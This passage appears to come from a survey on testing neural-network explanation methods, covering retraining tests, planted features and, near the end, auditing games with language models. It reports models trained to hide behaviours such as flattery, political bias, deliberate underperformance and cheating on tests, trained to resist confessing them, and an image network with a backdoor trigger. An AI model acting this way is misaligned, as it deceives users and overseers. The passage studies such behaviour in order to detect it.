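| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, top 10% kept |
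|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 44.8 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradients | 56.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 62.6 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.8 | 62.6 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 55.3 | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 10.4 | 53.4 |

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on the removal test, on all three datasets and at every share of pixels removed, except that Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random at 10%. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, didn't help. On Food-101, removing 90% of the pixels in SmoothGrad's order left an accuracy of 83.1%, compared with 84.5% on complete images.

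Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead of their average. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why the gain was so large, but they noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

On the keep test, the three methods that did worse than random on removal easily beat random, and on ImageNet the two methods that did best on removal fall slightly or well below it. Hooker and colleagues put the keep test in an appendix and considered it weak because the methods' scores were closer together. The reversal still needs explaining, because a ranking that finds the important pixels should do well on both tests.

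### What the network uses and what the data contain

Retraining answers a different question from the one a faithful explanation answers. Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels and three features. The features *x*₁ and *x*₂ both equal the label, and *x*₃ is a coin flip. The trained network reads only *x*₁. Its accuracy, and that of a network retrained on the same features, would be:

| Features available | Trained network | Retrained network |
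|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 100% |
| *x*₁ hidden | 50% | 100% |
| *x*₂ hidden | 100% | 100% |
| *x*₃ hidden | 100% | 100% |
| Only *x*₁ | 100% | 100% |
| Only *x*₂ | 50% | 100% |
| Only *x*₃ | 50% | 50% |

Hiding features from the trained network identifies *x*₁ as the one it uses. Removing any one feature and retraining does not change accuracy, because a copy of the label always remains. Keeping only one feature and retraining shows that *x*₃ is useless, but cannot distinguish *x*₁ from *x*₂. The retrained network learns from the remaining features, so its accuracy measures how well they predict the label rather than which features the original network used.

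Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the heat maps explain. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also expect accuracy to fall suddenly once the last copy of a redundant feature is gone, so they test removing several different shares of the pixels. In the example, accuracy falls to 50% once both *x*₁ and *x*₂ are gone.

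This shows that the pair matters for the task, but not which of the two the network uses. A heat map that ranks *x*₂ first, *x*₁ second and *x*₃ last gets the best possible ROAR result, although the network never uses *x*₂. A faithful map gives all the credit to *x*₁ and a score of zero to *x*₂ and *x*₃. If the tester breaks that tie at random, half the time they remove *x*₃ before *x*₂, and the faithful map gets a worse result.

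Hooker and colleagues exclude some models from ROAR, such as a decision stump, which bases its decision on a single feature. For such a model, a random ranking can look better than the best possible one when features are redundant. The same problem can also arise if a deep network learns to ignore a feature, though they consider deep networks safe because every feature can contribute to the output.

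Even Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data mixes the two questions. They generated 16 features that all contained the same random noise, with a faint signal about the label in only four of them. They then ranked the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible explanation. Hiding these features from a trained linear model quickly lowered its accuracy, while retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were hidden too. They conclude that the test without retraining was misleading.

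However, a linear model fitted to such data will generally give weight to the 12 features, because they help it estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The ranking is therefore badly wrong about which features carry information on the label, but less clearly wrong about which ones the model uses.

### How the removed region gives away the label

Retraining also creates a problem, because the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions these extra cues. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out and measured the consequences in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

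Their example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heat map marks the object, so the tester removes pixels on the left for one label and on the right for the other. The object is gone, but the position of the gap still indicates the label, so the retrained network's accuracy stays high and the heat map gets a bad score. This resembles the encoding explanations described earlier, except that nobody trained this explanation method to send a code.

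Rong and colleagues express the problem in terms of mutual information, *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *C* be the label, *M* the mask and *x*′ the altered image. Then:

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If the removed pixels all have the same colour, the altered image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

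To test how much the masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 masks from eight explanation methods, without any pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images. A small network could also identify the replaced pixels almost perfectly.

Leakage raises the retrained network's accuracy whichever pixels the tester removes. This lowers a method's score on the removal test and raises it on the keep test, which could explain much of the reversal in Hooker and colleagues' results. On Birdsnap, networks reached 64.6% accuracy with SmoothGrad's top tenth of the pixels and 65.0% with its bottom tenth, close to the 66.7% for complete images. Rong and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients was the best of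 four related methods on the keep test and the worst on the removal test.

### A better filling and no retraining

The remedy is to fill the gap so that its shape is hard to see. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on one another, so the method solves the equations for all of them together. They then add a little random noise to hide the exact relationship between the filled pixels and their neighbours.

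Rong and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how similarly the tests ranked the eight methods. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Comparison | Fixed colour | Neighbour filling |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and keep tests, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Removal and keep tests, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Removal test with and without retraining | 0.15 | 0.84 |
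| Keep test with and without retraining | 0.09 | 0.94 |

They dropped the retraining because of the last two rows. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), runs the original network on the filled images. Scoring Integrated Gradients took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware. ROAD is an intrinsic test because it fills the images using a fixed formula, which needs no trained network.

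This is good evidence that a test without retraining can sometimes replace one that requires it, but it covers a narrow range of methods. All eight are Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or variants of the two. The high correlations also compare ROAD with retraining on images that have the new filling, not with the original ROAR. Two tests can also agree because they share a bias. Retraining cannot identify which of the duplicate features above the network uses, so agreement with retraining would not always show that a test is accurate.

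### Heat maps that remove blocks

One bias that the two tests share is a preference for heat maps whose top-ranked pixels form clumps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels that both ignore the network, scattering the removed pixels at random or removing one random rectangle. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the accuracy after retraining was:

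| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. Removing scattered random pixels is therefore too weak a control for a method that removes whole objects. The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad might come partly from the shape of their masks, and removing a random block of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

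Song and colleagues then blurred real heat maps with two simple filters that used no information about the network or the image. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of pixels removed, Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78. Before any blurring, a map's total variation, which is low for smooth maps, accounted for 82–95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's heat maps brought its ROAR score level with those of the two leading methods.

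Their theoretical argument is that processing a heat map without access to the network cannot add information about the network, so a better ROAR score after blurring doesn't mean the map reveals more. They also prove that a map with no information about the network can get a better ROAR score than a map that has some. Suppose the first of two pixels equals the label and the second is a coin flip. A map that shows which pixel the network relies on will sometimes mark the second. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the network, but it gets the best possible ROAR score.

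The blurring results are less conclusive than the rectangle results because some of the improvement from blurring may be deserved. Averaging neighbouring scores adds no information, but it can make a noisy map a better guide to the important regions. This justification does not apply to random rectangles.

### Negative scores leave evidence behind

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, give another reason why popular methods score poorly on ROAR. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes those with negative scores last. A negative score means that a pixel counts against the label, often because it is evidence for another label. Such pixels can still contain a lot of information.

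Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of handwritten 1s and 7s, and both digits have the same vertical stroke. In the complete images, the stroke alone doesn't show which digit it belongs to. ROAR removes the stroke from images of 1s, where it is the main evidence for the label, but leaves it in images of 7s, where it counts against the label because it suggests a 1. A visible stroke in the altered dataset therefore always means 7, even though the stroke was ambiguous before the pixels were removed. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

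Even a pixel that supports the label can get a negative attribution if it supports another label more. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" have equal raw scores, so each has a probability of 0.5. A patch of fur that adds 0.5 to the raw score for "dog" and 2 to the raw score for "wolf" lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.18. The patch therefore gets a negative attribution for the "dog" probability, although it lies on the dog.

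Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores removes such evidence along with the rest. This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring the scores of the three basic methods moved them from below the random ranking to slightly above it. The sign therefore seems to explain why the basic methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad improved much more.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels. They also propose fine-tuning, which continues the training of the original network instead of starting again. In the cheapest version, they update only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into scores for the labels. They compared the tests on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL10), always leaving 10% of the pixels:

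| Test and dataset | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain, MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| Remove and retrain, CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| Remove and retrain, STL10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Keep and retrain, MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Keep and retrain, CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Keep and retrain, STL10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
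| Keep and tune final layer, MNIST | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| Keep and tune final layer, CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| Keep and tune final layer, STL10 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

All three methods do worse than random on the removal test, as Hooker and colleagues also found. Integrated Gradients is the worst of the three on MNIST but the best on STL10. It comes first on every keep test, though its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 after full retraining is smaller than the variation between runs.

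Part of this improvement could be leakage. On CIFAR-10, keeping the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranks lowest gives an accuracy of 84.2%, and keeping the top tenth gives 83.5%. Both are about 20 points higher than keeping a random tenth. The lowest-ranked pixels may do well because they contain negative evidence, or because the shape of the mask reveals the label, which would raise the method's score on a keep test. Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would help to separate the two explanations.

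Tuning the final layer uses 10% of the training images and nominally 10% of the epochs (passes through the training data), so Cai and colleagues report a hundredfold speed-up. In their experiments, they tuned for 10 epochs and fully retrained for 30, 80 or 300, depending on the network. The saving in images processed was therefore between 30-fold and 300-fold. Tuning also requires heat maps for only a tenth of the training images.

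### Judging a test by the method it favours

The keep tests rank Integrated Gradients first, which Cai and colleagues count in the tests' favour because the method's theory leads them to expect it. This is circular if the tests are meant to find out whether Integrated Gradients works. The problem is clearest in how they handle unexpected results. They blamed the test when ROAR ranked Integrated Gradients below random, but blamed the method when their own tests found it no better than random on Swin-T, a transformer trained on ImageNet.

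They have some independent grounds for both verdicts. The theorem about negative scores doesn't assume that any particular method is good. They also use a simple function, (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², to show how Integrated Gradients can fail. Along the straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), the two effects cancel and both features get a score of zero, although changing either one to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1. They suggest this kind of cancellation as one possible cause of the result on the transformer, but they didn't establish that it was.

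The theory also gives little reason to expect Integrated Gradients to come first. The method has the sum-to-output property, but as the previous section explained, this doesn't guarantee that the output rises with a feature that has a positive score. Cai and colleagues also replace the removed features with the baseline value that Integrated Gradients uses to compute its scores. They argue that an explanation relative to a baseline should be tested with that baseline. This is reasonable when testing one method, but in a comparison it favours Integrated Gradients over gradients and SmoothGrad, which have no baseline.

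Integrated Gradients has a further advantage on the digits, because with a black baseline it always gives their black background a score of zero. Ranking pixels by the size of their scores then separates the digit from the background even if the network's gradients are meaningless. When Cai and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels with the largest scores, the tuned network's accuracy was 11.35%. A network that always answers "1" gets the same accuracy, so the images were probably blank.

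Researchers can check a test without this circularity by running it on a network whose workings they already know, such as the one that reads only *x*₁. If that network's earlier layers pass on nothing about *x*₂, tuning the final layer gives 100% accuracy when only *x*₁ is available and 50% when only *x*₂ is. Final-layer tuning can therefore distinguish the two copies, which full retraining cannot. It loses this advantage if the earlier layers pass on *x*₂ and only the final layer ignores it, because the tuned layer can then learn to use *x*₂.

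### Networks that already accept masks

Another way to save computation is to train one extra network on randomly masked inputs and use it to score every method. The number of networks then doesn't grow with the number of methods, shares of features removed or repeated runs. Jethani and colleagues used such a network, EVAL-X, to expose encoding explanations.

The evaluator is still a different network from the one the heat maps explain. In the example with duplicate features, random masks would sometimes hide *x*₁ and sometimes *x*₂, so the evaluator would learn to use whichever is visible. It would then give *x*₁ and *x*₂ the same score, as retraining does. The evaluator can detect explanations that contain too little information about the label, but not those that select informative features the original network never used.

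A developer can avoid the mismatch by training the main network to handle masked inputs from the start. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes "masked fine-tuning", which makes texts with hidden words normal input for a language model. It also includes a statistical check on whether masked texts are in-distribution for the model. The tester can then hide words and run the model itself, with no retraining and no separate evaluator. If people will use this same model, its training isn't part of the test, so the test is intrinsic.

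But masked training changes the network. A network that uses only *x*₁ would be wrong half the time when *x*₁ was hidden, so masked training would teach it to use *x*₂ as well. Hiding *x*₁ afterwards would then leave its accuracy at 100%. That result is correct for the new network, which no longer needs *x*₁, but it doesn't show how much the original network relied on *x*₁. Masked training therefore suits a developer who has yet to train a model and can accept any effect on its accuracy, but not an auditor who has to explain the decisions of a network already in use.

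## Networks trained or built so that the right explanation is known

Retraining cannot show whether a network uses *x*₁ or its exact copy *x*₂. A tester can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which feature the network will rely on. This provides a known correct explanation, called a planted ground truth, to compare with a heat map. It is hard to prove that the network uses the planted feature, because another feature may predict the label just as well.

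### Making one feature the only clue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remove the competing clues by scrambling the labels:

1. Take photographs of two bird species.
2. Keep each photograph's label with probability *r*, and otherwise switch it to the other species.
3. Alter the photographs according to their new labels, for example by stamping a watermark on every "positive" one.
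4. Train a network on the result and measure its accuracy on new photographs prepared in the same way.

When *r* is 0.5, the labels are random, so the bird gives no information about the label and only the watermark does. In general, a network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.8, an accuracy reliably above 80% proves that the network uses the watermark. With 200 test images and *r* at 0.5, the chance of reaching 95% by luck without the watermark is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

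The score is the share of the heat map's total that falls in the altered region *F*:

Attr%(*F*) = (sum of |*s*ᵢ| over the features in *F*) / (sum of |*s*ᵢ| over all features)

The region has to include every place where an alteration could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network may classify an image as negative because the top has no watermark. A heat map that marks the top of that image is then correct.

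When *r* is 0.5 and the network is nearly perfect, Zhou and colleagues expect a share close to 100%. This is slightly stricter than their proof justifies, because high accuracy implies only that other features rarely change the predicted label. Those features could still slightly shift that label's probability, and a faithful map would show this effect.

The results fell well short of 100%. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks using five kinds of image alteration: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. They kept the 70% of networks with accuracy above 95%. SHAP did best of the five methods, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead a user about the reason for a negative prediction.

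The methods were no more reliable when Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of the alteration. Only SHAP on watermarks improved consistently as the alteration became more visible. This improvement is of little use to users, because they need the most help with the cues that are hardest to see.

In a version for text, they gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The network had to use the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. This may be because the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so other words that receive weight may still carry information about an article.

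Models that select a few words and predict from those alone did much better and nearly always selected the articles. They did worse when only half of each review had articles that matched the label. Some then selected articles from the other half, where the articles gave no information about the label.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (BAM), Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object onto ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A dog should be much more important to the object network than to the scene network, so a tester can check whether an explanation method shows this difference without knowing exactly how important the dog is to either network.

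The balanced design supports this expectation because every object appears equally often in every scene, so the objects give no information about the scene. Yang and Kim also checked it directly. The scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5% when they removed the objects, and the object network's rose from 91.1% to 93.1% when they replaced the scenes with grey. Each network's accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, when only the other network's feature remained, but this result adds little because a network can't identify something that has been removed from the image.

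They varied the importance of dogs more finely by pasting them into one to ten of the scene classes. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, a dog was a strong clue to that scene, and removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in every scene, removing them lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%.

BAM has three scores:

- **Model contrast:** the average attribution on the object in the object network, minus the average in the scene network. Higher is better.
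- **Input dependence:** how often the scene network's map gives a pasted object less attribution than the scene pixels it covers. Higher is better.
- **Input independence:** how often the map changes by less than 10% in a region when the tester adds a dog-like patch there, optimised to leave the network's output almost unchanged. Higher is better.

Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. Plain gradients did well on both input scores but had a low model contrast. Most other methods gave the patch much more attribution in over 80% of images, although the patch had almost no effect on the output. These included methods that multiply by the input, whose maps partly copy the image. As in the stability checks, a constant map would score perfectly on input independence but have zero model contrast.

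BAM takes far less compute than the retraining tests, because testers need to train its dozen or so networks only once and can reuse them for every method.

### Inserted triggers and compiled programs

A developer can also plant a trigger, a small pattern that switches the network's output, by adding a patch to some training images and changing their labels to a chosen one. The trained network then classifies ordinary images normally but gives the chosen label when the patch is present. The tester checks this by pasting the patch onto new images and counting how often the label switches.

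Casper and colleagues (2023) scored 16 attribution methods on a network with a trigger. They measured the average distance between each heat map and a mask equal to 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods were usually closer to the mask than an edge detector was, but all but one were nearly always farther from it than a blank map.

The loss to a blank map is weak evidence against the methods. If the trigger covers 4% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.04. A map that gives 1 to every trigger pixel and 0.1 to every other pixel has an error of 0.096, even though the trigger is easy to see in it. The same map gets 29% on the share that Zhou and colleagues use, compared with 4% for a uniform map.

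Instead of training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, a researcher can write its weights directly. Tracr, a 2023 compiler, translates a short program into these weights. One program computes, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are "x". One layer marks every "x" and a later layer averages the marks, so the tester knows which part of the network does which step. However, compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones.

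InterpBench is a 2024 collection of small transformers, trained so that their weights are closer to those of ordinary networks. The researchers assign each step of a known algorithm to a part of the network. Suppose the algorithm adds two numbers and compares the sum with a third. During training, they run the network on 2 + 3, copy the activity of the "sum" part into a run on 4 + 4, and reward the network for answering as if the sum were 5. They also swap the activity of parts with no assigned step and penalise any change in the output. They then repeat the swaps on new inputs to check that the network follows the algorithm. This ground truth suits explanations that name internal parts, and the section on those explanations covers the scores.

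### Looking for a false cue

Planted features can also test whether explanations expose a false cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on images of birds against a sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate when shown only the backgrounds, so it had learned the cue.

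That check shows that the background was enough for the network, but not that the network ignored the animals. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found high accuracy on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. A map that marked the dog could therefore have been faithful.

Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, the image-similarity measure from the weight-randomisation tests, to compare maps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct answer. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against a mask that gave all the credit to the background, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a mask weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. High scores against the second mask are weaker evidence because they partly measure how consistent a method's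 maps are with each other.

In one study, 54 people saw heat maps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling a dog-breed classifier. With gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for a network that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both networks. Most participants noticed that the faulty network's maps marked unexpected regions, but some still recommended it.

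In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later examined whether a user can find a cue without knowing what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

To check whether a network relies on the cue, they take images without the cue that the network assigns to other classes. They add the cue and measure how often the prediction switches to the cue's class. If adding a tag switches the prediction for 180 of 200 X-rays, the score is 0.9. They call a network "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 and "normal" if its score stays below 0.1 for every cue and class.

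The table gives the similarity between heat maps of tagged images and a mask that marks only the tag. A good method should score high when the network uses the tag and low when it doesn't.

| Images | Network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
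| Knee X-rays | uses the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays | ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation marks the tag even in networks that ignore it, which fits the earlier evidence that it marks edges whatever the network has learned. It would look like the best method in a test that included only networks that use the tag. On the dogs, no method separates the two kinds of network by more than 0.07, and gradients score higher for the network that ignores the tag. A planted-feature test therefore needs a matching network without the planted feature.

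All four methods failed to reveal reliance on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it. So did TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "stripes", affects a label. TCAV did detect the tag and the stripes when the user asked about them.

Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown cue by making heat maps only for images without it. On the hand X-rays, they compared maps from networks trained with the cue and networks trained without it. The similarity was 0.37 for gradient maps and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a user to the cue. The similarity of 0.37 is not enough to show that gradient maps would, because two networks trained separately on clean data might also give different maps, and a user normally has only one network to look at.

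This failure can occur even when the method is faithful. A heat map describes one decision, so a faithful map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image. The user has to come across an image with the cue and then recognise it.

A second study, with 200 people, compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation at all. Half of the design warned participants about possible false cues. These are the median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

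| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious network. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV helped somewhat by lowering its rating from 4 to 3, but a neutral rating would not stop a hospital from using a faulty network.

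### Behaviours hidden in language models

Since 2025, researchers have used the same idea to test tools for examining language models. They train a model to behave in an unusual way and hide it, then measure whether an investigator with a given tool can identify the behaviour. In these auditing games, an explanation counts as good if it leads to the right conclusion.

The first investigators were people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found a hidden objective that Marks and colleagues had trained into a model in 2025. In another game that year, teams that could only talk to the models could not tell which ones were deliberately underperforming. A team cannot repeat a game once it knows the answer, so later work replaced the people with a language model.

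AuditBench has 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some copies of Llama 3.3 70B on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The method that penalised disclosures directly worked better.

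To check that the behaviours had been planted, they ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and another language model judged the responses. Every target showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 smaller AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the relevant responses, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above that of the unaltered Qwen3-14B. Only 7 passed. If a model doesn't show its supposed behaviour, an investigator who fails to find it hasn't made a mistake.

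The AuditBench investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the target, uses one extra tool and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour. It investigates each target 16 times per tool, so testing one tool takes 896 investigations.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
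| A helper model writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. For tools that do use them, results depended on how the target model was trained. Five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

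A low score may result from how the investigator used the tool. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found components related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. But for a model biased against AI regulation, investigators succeeded in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 with chat and the sparse autoencoder. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in English, the number of successes rose to 14. However, it reached 15 with a helper model that wrote openings for the target's replies and had no access to the target's internals. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also reports work in which activation oracles gave investigating agents no clear gain.

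Another benchmark, *Pando* (2026), trains language models to answer yes or no by following a decision tree over ten named fields, such as the entries in a form. The investigator sees ten random inputs with the model's answers, with or without a tool's output for each, and then predicts the model's answers on new inputs. The score is the accuracy of those predictions, so no judge has to decide whether an open-ended guess is close enough.

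### Whether the results carry over

The main objection to planted features is that they may be simpler or stronger than the features a network learns in ordinary training. A watermark that alone determines the label is an extreme case. Daroya and colleagues say such tests are informative but don't capture typical use of networks on natural data. For hidden behaviours, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviours that nobody planted.

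The best evidence on transfer comes from varying how a behaviour is trained into a model while keeping its strength the same. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Six of their seven training methods added the quirk to a finished model. The seventh rewrote part of the data in one of the model's original training stages, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else.

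They tuned the training so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it at rates within 6 percentage points of a common reference. Four tools for reading the models' internal activity still gave very different results depending on the training method. Models that had learned the quirk during the original stage were often harder to read than the others. Models that had learned it by imitating the answers of a model with the quirk were also often harder to read, usually by a wide margin. Apart from these patterns, no training method made models consistently easier or harder to read across quirks, tools and types of model.

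This is strong evidence against assuming that success on one planted model will transfer, even to another planted model with the same behaviour. It is weaker evidence about natural behaviours, because the models had only about a billion parameters and even the more realistic training used deliberately altered data. AuditBench provides similar evidence from much larger models, where the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of target and 22.2% on the hardest.

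Yang and Kim reply that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. *Pando* makes the same argument for language models. If so, planted tests can rule out a method even if passing them does not show that it works. The results on training methods support the argument, because the more natural forms of training often made the task harder for the tools.

But the reply works only if the planted case is easier for the method, and sometimes it isn't. AuditBench trains its models to resist confessing, whereas a model with an accidental bias would not resist. A method designed for ordinary trained weights may fail on a compiled transformer because its weights are so unusual. Planting a behaviour may also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a planted model should keep its general abilities as well as show the behaviour. According to its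 table of earlier work, the 2025 study of a hidden-objective model reported results only for the behaviour.

Failures that don't depend on such oddities are the most informative. When Guided Backpropagation marks a tag that the network ignores, unusual training can't explain the error, because the network is an ordinary one that never learned to use the tag. A low share of attribution on a watermark is also hard to explain away, since the watermark is visible and the network demonstrably needs it.

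Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before relying on it. The developer trains networks that must use certain known features and checks that the method finds them. Because the results vary so much, the test should include both faint and obvious features, and should add them in more than one way.

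## Explanations that name training examples

Training-data attribution scores each training example for its effect on the output, whereas a heat map scores parts of the input. For a photograph labelled "dog", the highest scores might go to five pictures of terriers. These scores imply something about what the network would have done without those pictures, so the direct test is to remove them and retrain the network.

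Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warn in *TRAK* that two images can look alike without one having much influence on how the network treats the other, so looking at the images is not enough to evaluate an explanation that names training examples. They retrained a network that matches images with captions, each time leaving out 400 training pairs. Leaving out the pairs most similar to a target pair lowered the target's match score by 0.11, while leaving out the pairs that their own method, TRAK, ranked highest lowered it by 0.36.

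### Removing one example at a time

Leave-one-out retraining removes a single training example and measures the change in output:

Effect of example *i* = *f*(all examples) − *f*(all examples except *i*)

Here *f*(*S*) is the output of a network trained on the set *S*, such as its raw score for "dog". A good attribution method should give high scores to the examples with large effects.

Measuring the effect of each image in a training set of 50,000 requires training 50,000 new networks. One image among so many usually changes the output very little, and chance differences between training runs can hide the change.

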